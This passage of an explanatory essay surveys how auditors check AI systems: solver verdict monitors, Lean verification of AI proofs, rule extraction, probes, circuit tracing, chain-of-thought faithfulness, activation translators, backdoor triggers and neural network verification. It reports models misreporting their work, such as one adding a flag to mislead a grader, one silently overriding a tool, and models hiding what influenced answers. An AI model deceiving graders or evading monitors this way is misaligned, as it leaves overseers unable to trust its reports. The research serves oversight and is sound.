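Huang and Deng write the requirement as an equation. Let v be the solver's verdict, and let ρ be a fixed table that converts verdicts into conclusions, so that ρ(unsat) is "the property holds" and ρ(sat) is "the property fails". If a is the report and ê(a) is the conclusion stated in it, a faithful report satisfies

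$$\hat{e}(a) = \rho(v)$$

Huang and Deng prove that a monitor must compare the report's conclusion with ρ(v) to catch every wrong conclusion. A monitor that only checks that the report repeats the verdict correctly will accept "the solver returned unsat, so the property fails". One that only checks the report for internal consistency will accept "the solver returned sat, so the property fails" even when the solver returned unsat.

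A program that can make this comparison has already computed the right conclusion, so it should output ρ(v) directly. The model can still write an explanation, but the program should write the line stating whether the property holds. This also matters for security, because untrusted text in the model's input can make the model's report contradict a correct verdict. Huang and Deng found that warning the model reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

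The remedy works when a fixed table can turn every possible verdict into a conclusion. It doesn't cover the explanation around that conclusion, so an auditor should treat the explanation as unchecked. It also can't correct a bad translation into logic, since ρ(v) is based on the formula as written, even if that formula misstates the original question.

### What a Lean check of an AI proof establishes

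Machine-checked mathematics is the strongest case for this approach because mathematicians have precise definitions and unusually good tools for checking proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community declared full confidence in it a day later.

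According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the community had confirmed four things:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
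- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outside developers wrote in other programming languages.

The last check uses the same idea as a solver's certificate. Lean uses a small program, the kernel, to check every proof, no matter how a person or an AI found it. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and that people found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Developers responded by writing more checkers. Two of those that accepted Alpöge's proof come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

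Together, these checks establish that the formal statement follows from Lean's basic axioms, so nobody has to read the 17 million lines to be confident of that. But The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out that Lean can't check whether a statement is the intended one. A person still has to read the statement and every definition it depends on.

The amount a person must read to check a formal statement varies enormously. When Anthropic used Claude to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and the models produced 13 million lines. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, is much harder to state. The Xena post estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial to the formal statement, and its author hadn't met anyone who had carefully checked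 all the unusual groups among them. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that a system from the AI company Axiom proved it, since a misstatement would often be false and have no proof. No comparable test exists for the translation of a traffic rule into logic.

It's also worth checking that the Lean code contains the claimed theorem. Xena reports that of 290 results OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but readers can easily take "comes with Lean code" to mean that Lean has checked the result.

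The formal statement of Erdős Problem 124 differed from the intended problem. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI Aristotle proved the formal version in Google DeepMind's collection. In the discussion archived as *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for somebody to confirm that the statement was correct before everyone got excited. The formal version contained an unintended extra hypothesis, although Aristotle's proof didn't rely on it. The English version was also wrong. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Aristotle had therefore proved a real theorem, but probably an easier one than Erdős had in mind.

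The project behind *Formal Conjectures* has corrected 291 such misstatements. It sorts them by whether the translation was wrong, the original left something unsaid, or the original was itself wrong. About 83% were misrepresentations or semantic errors, which are both faults in the translation. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a vague original. The problem was worded so loosely that the first Lean proof settled one reading of it, and it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that one.

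AI review of a statement doesn't yet replace human review. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize part of statistical learning theory, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of review by the AI trying to prove them. The AI kept failing and proposed ever larger rewrites of the proofs. A person then found that the statements were false by constructing counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

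In Epoch AI's benchmark of open Erdős problems, a mathematician reviewed each statement that the AI pipeline had formalized, and a program checks the proofs that models submit. Engineers could do the same for traffic law, with a lawyer approving each formula before the solver uses it. Reviewing every formula is practical for a fixed rule set, but if a system writes new logic for every question, a company that reviews only a sample leaves the rest without human review.

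## Inspecting a network that has learned its rules

A lawyer can approve a formula because it is written down, but in the embedded design the running system contains only weights. The auditor therefore first has to work out which rules the network follows.

### Three symbols in two units

Each unit in a network turns its inputs into one number, its activation. Suppose part of the car's network has only two units to represent three symbols. Training could produce the activations below. When a scene contains several symbols, their activations are added together.

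| On the street | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 |
| Red light | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Green light | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Pedestrian and red light | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

A later layer can recover a symbol by multiplying the two activations by that symbol's pair of numbers and adding the results. When only a pedestrian is present, this gives 1 for the pedestrian symbol and −0.5 for each light, so a cut-off at 0.25 identifies all three correctly. The same cut-off works for every scene with one or two of the symbols. It fails when all three are present, because the activations cancel out and the later layers receive the same input as for an empty street. The car would then drive on, and this could happen at a junction with two sets of traffic lights and a pedestrian.

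An auditor who studied only unit 1 would miss this fault and couldn't tell a red light from a green one, since both give −0.5. Researchers call this a distributed representation, in which each symbol is spread across several units and each unit helps represent several symbols. Rules built on such symbols overlap too. The weight from unit 1 to "stop" affects both halves of the rule about pedestrians and red lights, so an engineer who adjusts it to fix one half also changes the other.

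The network also has no list of its rules. An auditor who reads a rule file to the end has seen every rule, but one who has found five rules in a network has no comparable way to know whether there is a sixth.

Researchers disagree about how often units in real networks have several unrelated jobs. The leading explanation for such units has been superposition, in which a network with too few units uses the same ones for unrelated concepts, as in the table. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI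 had rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. He calls his view a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what qualifies as a single job.

The reaction was mixed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. In the same article, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

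Even if Cammarata is right, an auditor would still have to work out which combinations of thousands of neurons make the car stop, because a label such as "pedestrian" on a neuron describes only what that neuron responds to.

### Copying the network's behaviour into rules

Rule extraction avoids the weights. The auditor treats the network as a source of answers and fits readable rules to them. A classic algorithm is TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in the 1990s. It builds a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in a decision, and for the car it would work roughly like this:

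1. Run the network on a set of images and record its decisions, whether or not they are correct.
2. Find the question that best separates "stop" from "go", such as "Is there a red light?" A question can also take the form "Are at least two of these three things present?"
3. Move to the branch where a further question could most improve the match with the network, taking into account how many images reach it.
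4. If too few images reach that branch, generate new ones that fit its conditions and run the network on those too.
5. Repeat until the tree reaches a size limit that the auditor has chosen.

The fourth step gives TREPAN an advantage over ordinary tree-building programs, which run short of examples deep in the tree. TREPAN can always query the network for more answers. For the car, this requires a simulator that can draw, say, a pedestrian at night in the rain. The tree's tests must also use features that a person can understand. A tree that tests whether pixel 40,312 is brighter than 0.6 is no easier to audit than the weights, so someone has to supply symbols for the images, and those symbols are difficult to check.

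Fidelity is the share of cases in which the extracted rules give the same answer as the network. If the tree and the network agree on 970 of 1,000 new images, fidelity is 97%. But if the network answers "go" for 900 of those images and "stop" for the rest, a tree that always answers "go" would have 90% fidelity without matching any of the network's "stop" answers. An auditor should therefore ask for separate fidelity figures for "stop", for "go", and for the situations that matter most.

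Rule extraction can also hide a fault in the network. Suppose the network ignores pedestrians at night, and such scenes make up 1% of the images. The extracted rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" can then have a fidelity of 99%. An auditor who compared the rule with the law would approve it, although the missing 1% contains the fault that should have prevented the car's approval. Every disagreement between the rules and the network is therefore worth examining.

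In *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning, 79 of which extract knowledge from trained networks. They found that researchers evaluate their methods so differently that results are hard to compare, and that few studies test the explanations on people. They also warn of surrogate drift, in which the extracted rules and the network stop matching. Retraining the network could cause this.

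### What 3,000 agreements establish

Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 images at random and finds no disagreement between the rules and the network. If the true disagreement rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The largest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no disagreements satisfies

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

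The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. With three disagreements instead of none, the bound would rise to about 0.26%. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million images without a disagreement.

The result doesn't hold for images that the auditor used to build the tree, because the tree was fitted to them. The images must also be independent. At ten frames a second, 3,000 consecutive video frames cover five minutes of one street, and most are nearly identical.

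More importantly, the bound applies only to the distribution the auditor sampled. If one image in 100,000 shows a person in a wheelchair on a crossing, a random sample of 3,000 has a 97% chance of containing none. The rules could then be wrong about every wheelchair user and still pass. Even on ordinary streets, a rate of 0.1% allows 36 disagreements an hour in a car that makes ten decisions a second.

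### Information a network has and information it uses

Extraction describes what the network decides. To learn how it decides, researchers look at its activations, often with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a symbol from them. For example, the auditor collects activations for images with and without pedestrians, trains the probe on most of them, and tests it on the rest. If the probe is right 98% of the time, the activations contain information about pedestrians.

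Decoding a symbol with a probe doesn't show that the network's decision depends on it. The image contains information about pedestrians, and so do the first layers of almost any network that processes it, including one built for an unrelated task such as sorting photographs. A powerful probe may also compute the symbol from raw details that no later layer combines in that way. Researchers often keep probes very simple to reduce this risk, but a simple probe still measures only correlation.

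Correlation can be enough to detect a behavior. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in how it is scored instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal while the model is running. But to find out whether the pedestrian symbol made the car stop, an auditor has to change something inside the network.

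The auditor usually starts with two images that differ in one respect. Suppose the network gives "stop" a score of 0.95 for a street with a pedestrian and 0.05 for the same street without one. The auditor runs the first image again but replaces one group of activations with their values from the second. If the score falls to 0.35, the replacement has removed 0.60 of the 0.90 difference, or about two thirds. Those activations evidently carry much of the pedestrian's effect on the decision.

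An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the network may not use those activations or may have a second copy of the same information elsewhere. If either copy is enough to produce "stop", removing only one won't change the decision, and both will look irrelevant when tested separately. Replacements can also create combinations of activations that no real image produces, and the network's response to these may reveal little about normal driving.

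### Tracing one deduction through Gemma

*A Implies B* (2024) shows how far this method can go. Its researchers, at Purdue University and Google, gave language models small logic problems such as this one:

- Rules: If A or B is true, then so is C. If D is true, then so is E.
- Facts: A and D are true, but B is false.
- Question: Is C true or false?

The model had to write a short proof beginning "A is true", followed by the value of C. The researchers studied only the first word of the proof. To get it right, the model had to find the relevant rule, then the relevant facts, and choose between them. When Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the two smaller of the three models, made mistakes on these "or" problems, they always got the first word wrong.

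Changing the question from C to E changes the correct first word from A to D. The researchers measured the model's preference as the difference between its scores for the two words. They then ran the original problem many times, each time replacing one component's output with its output from the altered problem, and recorded how far the preference moved towards D.

The most important components were attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. In Gemma-2-9B, which wrote a correct proof for about 83% of the "or" problems, 13 heads formed the circuit, the set of components that carries out the task. The researchers sorted these heads into four families by function. They then kept these heads in their normal state and froze all the others at their values for the altered problem. The last column shows how much of the normal preference remained.

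| Heads kept in their normal state | What the missing heads do | Preference remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | – | 0.94 |
| All but the 4 rule-locating heads | Find the rule that the question asks about | −0.97 |
| All but the 3 rule-moving heads | Carry that information to where the answer begins | −0.40 |
| All but the 4 fact-processing heads | Pick out the relevant facts | 0.17 |
| All but the 2 decision heads | Select the first word | −1.11 |
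| None | – | −1.00 |

A value of −1 means the model prefers the wrong word as strongly as it normally prefers the right one. The 13 heads alone are therefore almost enough to produce the preference, and they stop producing it if any of the four families is missing.

The researchers also tested the functions they had assigned to the heads. In one test, they swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer but does change where a rule-locating head has to attend. Replacing the activations that mark each rule's position had the largest effect at the rule-locating heads. This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the explanation correctly predicted the result of an experiment that could have contradicted it.

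The 94% figure is a share of the average preference between two words, measured for the first word of the answer on one kind of problem. It doesn't mean that researchers understand 94% of the model's behaviour, or even 94% of its answers to logic problems. The rules were also in the prompt, where the heads could retrieve them. An auditor of an embedded design usually wants to find rules that training has stored in the weights, and this experiment doesn't show how to do that.

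The map does not transfer exactly to other networks. The larger Gemma-2-27B has the same four families of heads, but it also has heads that respond to the words "and" and "or", and some of its fact-processing heads bypass the decision heads. Small three-layer networks trained only on this task were almost perfectly accurate but mixed the steps together. An auditor may therefore find it harder to divide a network trained for one job into readable steps than a general language model.

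Later studies find similar structures. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses interventions to isolate attention heads that turn words into abstract symbols, heads that continue the abstract pattern, and heads that retrieve the matching word. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct phases of reasoning in four models, but only for short symbolic prompts with one or two steps. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the heads behind each part of a written deduction. It examines only attention, so it would miss any mechanism elsewhere in the network.

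### When the model writes out its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model decides whether a driver broke the law, its chain of thought may name the rule, list the facts and draw the conclusion. An auditor can read that in a minute, which is far more convenient than tracing attention heads. The chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

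Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer by removing or changing the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several common tests. One compares the model's answer with the answer it gives when it has no chance to reason. Others insert a mistake into the reasoning, rephrase it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same after a serious mistake or with filler, the written steps probably didn't produce it. The steps might still describe the computation that did, so these tests measure whether the model needs the text more directly than they measure whether the text is true.

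Another test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B when the hint is added, the hint influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites 2025 experiments in which reasoning models mentioned the hint in only 1% to 20% of the cases where it had influenced their answer.

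It also cites a 2026 evaluation by Young of 12 models with published weights. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted it better than model size did. Another 2026 experiment damaged individual steps and found that they stopped influencing the answer about 70% to 85% of the way through the text, when the answer was effectively settled.

These percentages measure different things, so an auditor can't average them into one rate. Hints are also a hard case because a model can follow one without writing out any reasoning, whereas it may need to write down intermediate results to complete a long calculation. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work with a similar finding, that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It also separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a problem from the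 text. A chain of thought can appear faithful in every step and still be useless for monitoring because it leaves out a key factor.

Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. They studied two indirect measures of monitorability at OpenAI: how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some architecture changes raised the first, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and model-generated training data could raise the second.

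*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives two current examples. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who accepted written reasoning as evidence about an earlier model should test its reliability again before accepting it for a newer one.

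### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand networks completely by breaking them into readable components. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey reports that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the concern that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative and a growing need to investigate why models have misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, which Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

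Tools that translate activations into ordinary language are a large part of Anthropic's new programme. Lindsey argues for them partly on the grounds that they work well enough to be useful now, and Anthropic already monitors its deployed models with systems based on them. They also cover what a model's written reasoning leaves out. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

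An ordinary probe answers only the question that somebody trained it to answer. *LatentQA* describes a more flexible decoder that answers open-ended questions about activations, but the researchers had to supply training examples pairing activations with descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train such a tool without knowing the right description. One copy of the language model turns a list of activations, h, into a short text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training rewards texts that allow an accurate reconstruction, ĥ. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

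$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here h̄ is the average activation. A tool that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score resembles the fidelity of extracted rules, except that it compares activations instead of decisions. The reconstructions therefore miss between a fifth and two fifths of the variation in the activations, and the missing part may be important.

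In one example relevant to auditors, Claude Mythos Preview was told during training not to use macros in a piece of code. It used one anyway and added a flag indicating that it had used none. Its written output contained no sign of why, but the translated activations described the flag as a way to mislead a presumed grader.

In another example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translations suggested that it had worked out its own answer before calling the tool, and a separate method of tracing influence supported this. The model's own answer was right here, but in a system that keeps its rules in a separate component, a model could presumably override a solver's verdict in the same way, and the log would still show that it had called the solver.

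The translations also contain invented claims. One translation of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. The broad theme of a translation was right more often than its details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring positions in the text were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check claims like these against the text, but they had nothing comparable for checking claims about what a model believes.

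The researchers tested some of those claims by editing the translations. Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number and given a hint that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation, rebuilt the activations from the edited text, and pushed the model's activations in the direction of the resulting difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a push in a random direction. In another test, a similar edit changed the planned rhyme of a poem only about half the time. An auditor can use these tools to form hypotheses, but each hypothesis needs a check of this kind before an audit report presents it as a finding.

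### A rule that nobody suspects

Suppose someone tampered with the car's training data, and the network learned to drive through a red light whenever a small yellow sticker is on the pole. If an auditor happens to test an image with the sticker and the car drives on, repeating the test without the sticker is enough to show that the unwanted rule exists.

Showing that there is no such rule is far harder. If the sticker appears in one image in a million, a random sample of 3,000 images has a 99.7% chance of not containing it. A probe for stickers would help, but only an auditor who already suspected stickers would train one. A careful circuit study of how the car stops at ordinary red lights could be correct in every detail and still miss the extra rule, because that rule does nothing when there is no sticker.

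Interventions can rule out some explanations. In the Gemma experiment, freezing the heads outside the circuit removed only about 6% of the model's preference, so no other set of heads can have contributed much on average. But this conclusion covers only the problems the researchers tested. For the sticker, the auditor needs a conclusion about images nobody has tried, which requires a formal proof about the network.

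## Proving properties of the network and of the whole system

A proof can rule out failures caused by the sticker, but only for one photograph at a time. An auditor can take a recorded image of a red light, mark a 20-by-20-pixel patch on the pole, and check whether the network still outputs "stop" whatever colours those 400 pixels have. The number of possible colourings has about 2,890 digits, so no test can try them all. Formal verification can sometimes settle the question by analysing the network's arithmetic. If the proof succeeds, no sticker that fits in the patch can make the car run the light in that photograph.

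### Cases and bounds

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and returns "proved", a counterexample, or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the two standard measures of a verifier's quality. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. An auditor can still use an incomplete verifier, which sometimes returns "unknown" for a network that meets the condition, but an unsound one is dangerous because it can approve a faulty network.

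Much of the research concerns networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. Here is a tiny example, in which x is the change in brightness of one patch, from −1 to 1:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad \text{go} = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose the car drives on if the "go" score reaches 1.5. The property to prove is that it never does.

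An exact solver splits the problem into cases according to which units are on. Within each case, only additions and multiplications by constants remain, and standard methods handle these quickly. If only the first unit is on, "go" equals x, which is at most 1. If only the second is on, "go" equals −x, which is also at most 1. If neither is on, x must be 0, and so is "go". The units can't both be on. "Go" therefore never reaches 1.5, and the property holds.

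A faster method computes bounds layer by layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so "go" lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method doesn't track that both units depend on the same x and so allows both to output 1 at once.

Splitting the input range fixes this. For x from 0 to 1, the second unit outputs 0 and "go" is at most 1. For x from −1 to 0, the first unit outputs 0 and "go" is again at most 1. The best current verifiers use this strategy, called branch and bound, with tighter bounds than these.

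There is also a very cheap check based on a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how fast the gap between two output scores can change as the input moves. If "stop" leads "go" by a margin m, no input within a distance ε can reverse the order as long as

$$m > L\,\varepsilon$$

With a margin of 0.6 and a Lipschitz bound L of 2, the decision is safe at any distance below 0.3. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that such a check takes milliseconds per input. The check can fail to certify a safe decision because L usually overstates how sensitive the network is.

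### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once. But unless P equals NP, which is still an open question, no algorithm can quickly find or rule out counterexamples for every network. Checking each combination of active and inactive units separately means checking up to 2^n combinations for n units, or about 10^90 for the 300-unit networks that Katz and colleagues studied.

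This result covers the worst case, and real networks are often much easier to verify. The *Reluplex* solver puts off deciding units for as long as possible, and many never need to be decided. Katz and colleagues used it on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for instance, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units.

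NP-completeness does mean that an auditor can't predict from a network's size how long a proof will take.

### VNN-COMP 2026

Organizers of an annual competition run every entered verifier on the same tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 tasks in 24 sets, and each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 tasks (93.8%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

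Six of the 24 sets show how much the difficulty varied:

| Task | Parameters in the network | Time limit per question | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
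| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The four image tasks all test whether a label stays the same when the pixels change slightly. Other tasks in the competition included checking that a predicted power-grid plan stays close to the physical limits and that a controller keeps a simulated drone stable.

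The original proofs for ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within the time limit of about two minutes per question.

Nearly a third of the questions behind the 93.8% came from the sentence task, whose network is tiny and has only 30 inputs. Without that task, the winner's share is 90.9%. The proposers also chose the questions, sometimes removing easy ones and sometimes choosing a size of change that tools could plausibly handle. The percentage therefore isn't an estimate of how often an auditor would succeed with a new network. For a car, the traffic sign row is the most sobering, because no tool proved any of its 45 properties.

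The VGG16 row shows that size alone doesn't prevent a proof. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, but some of its verification questions allow only one pixel to change, so the verifier has little to track. Large language models are much larger, with billions of parameters.

### Can an auditor trust a verifier's "proved"?

Verifiers have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect or unsupported answer from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they penalize a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. No tool produced one for the vision transformers, but ACT received penalties for ten answers on other tasks. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools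 to output the proof whenever they claim to have one, so that a separate program could check it, as with a solver's certificate.

Floating-point arithmetic is a subtler problem. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so they often have to round. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which comes to 0 in the common 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format. The result can also depend on the order of operations, and a graphics processor that adds many numbers in parallel may not always add them in the same order. Most verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that never rounds. Szász and colleagues conclude that none of the leading verifiers they know of is sound for the network people actually run.

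Rounding errors seem to have little practical effect on ordinary networks. Murray used three normally trained image classifiers to test a certifier whose code came with a formal proof. The search found false certificates only for changes of size 0.00000004 to 0.000002, and none at the standard sizes, between 0.141 and 0.3. But Murray showed that someone who controls the weights can magnify the rounding errors until false certificates appear at the standard sizes, with little loss of accuracy. An auditor who receives a network from a supplier should therefore ask for a bound on the rounding errors. Murray's method calculates this bound and requires the margin to exceed it.

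The competition had to compromise on the same issue. If a counterexample breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the network's outputs, the tool that found it gets full points, but the organizers don't use it to penalize a tool that claims to have proved the property. Two tools can therefore both get full points for opposite answers about whether the property holds in a borderline case.

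### Stable near one image, or stopping for every pedestrian

The usual property for an image classifier is local robustness. For a network f and a particular image x, it requires

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

for every image x′. In words, small changes to the pixels don't change the decision.

If each of the three colour values of a million pixels may stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, such a proof covers about 3^3,000,000 images, a number with 1.4 million digits. It doesn't cover a photograph of the same pedestrian standing a step further to the left, because that changes many pixels by a lot. The property also doesn't require the decision to be right. A network that fails to stop for a pedestrian in a dark coat may still satisfy it by making the same mistake on every image in the set.

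"The car stops for every pedestrian" is a different kind of property. To prove it, the verifier needs conditions on pixel values that define the set of all images containing a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write those conditions. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out that if engineers could define a stop sign in pixels, they could program the detector directly, without machine learning.

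The aircraft networks avoid this difficulty because their five inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so "the other aircraft is more than a certain distance away" is a simple condition on one input. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for robots and vehicles, describes the general problem as a gap between goals such as not harming people, which are too ambiguous to formalize, and individual pixels, which have no meaning that a requirement could refer to.

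### A second network as the definition of a pedestrian

Xie and colleagues propose filling the gap with another neural network. Engineers train a specification network, g, whose only job is to recognize pedestrians, and then state the property as

$$g(x) = \text{pedestrian} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{stop}$$

This is a precise condition on the outputs of two networks. A program can translate both networks and the negated property into one logical formula, and an existing solver can search for an image that satisfies it, meaning one in which g reports a pedestrian and the car drives on.

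The proof is only as reliable as g. If g doesn't recognize a person in a wheelchair, the condition on the left is false for that image, and the property holds whatever the car does. If g instead mistakes a pattern of noise for a pedestrian, the solver may return that noise as a counterexample, although no camera will record it. Xie and colleagues note that counterexamples to properties about all inputs are often useless for this reason. Another network that recognizes ordinary road scenes could exclude such images, but the proof would then depend on that network too.

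The two networks may also make the same mistakes, especially if they learned from the same photographs. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or inspection bodies, such as Germany's TÜV, could supply specification networks.

If the proof succeeds, any pedestrian the car doesn't stop for must be one that g missed, so the car's failure rate can't be higher than g's miss rate. The auditor has to estimate that miss rate by testing g on labelled images. If g recognizes all of 3,000 randomly chosen pedestrians, its miss rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, and the same limit applies to the car's failure rate on streets like those in the sample. This limit is still a statistical estimate, despite the proof, and the auditor could have got it by testing the car's network directly on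 the same images.

The approach becomes worthwhile if many people use the same specification network g. A regulator could test g on millions of images, and every manufacturer could then formally verify its own network against it. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, since a g that recognizes pedestrians very well would probably be large, and the solver has to analyze both networks at once.

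### What a separate solver adds to the problem

In the separate design, a proof about the whole system, from pixels to decision, still has to cover the network, even though solvers can already prove properties of the rules and the network only has to supply a few symbols. When those symbols have probabilities, the rules make the calculation harder.

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, study a driving example with two networks that look at the same image. One reports whether there is a red light and whether there is a car ahead. The other chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car ahead. Let b, r and c be the probabilities of braking, a red light and a car ahead. The rule holds if the car brakes, or if it doesn't brake and there is neither a red light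 nor a car ahead, so the probability that it holds is

$$p = b + (1-b)(1-r)(1-c)$$

Suppose a verifier has shown that, for all small changes to an image, b stays in [0.6, 0.9], r in [0.3, 0.4] and c in [0.1, 0.2]. More braking raises p, while a more probable red light or car lowers it. The extremes are therefore

$$p_{\min} = 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.792$$

$$p_{\max} = 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.963$$

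Manginas and colleagues count an image as robust if p stays above 0.5, so this one passes.

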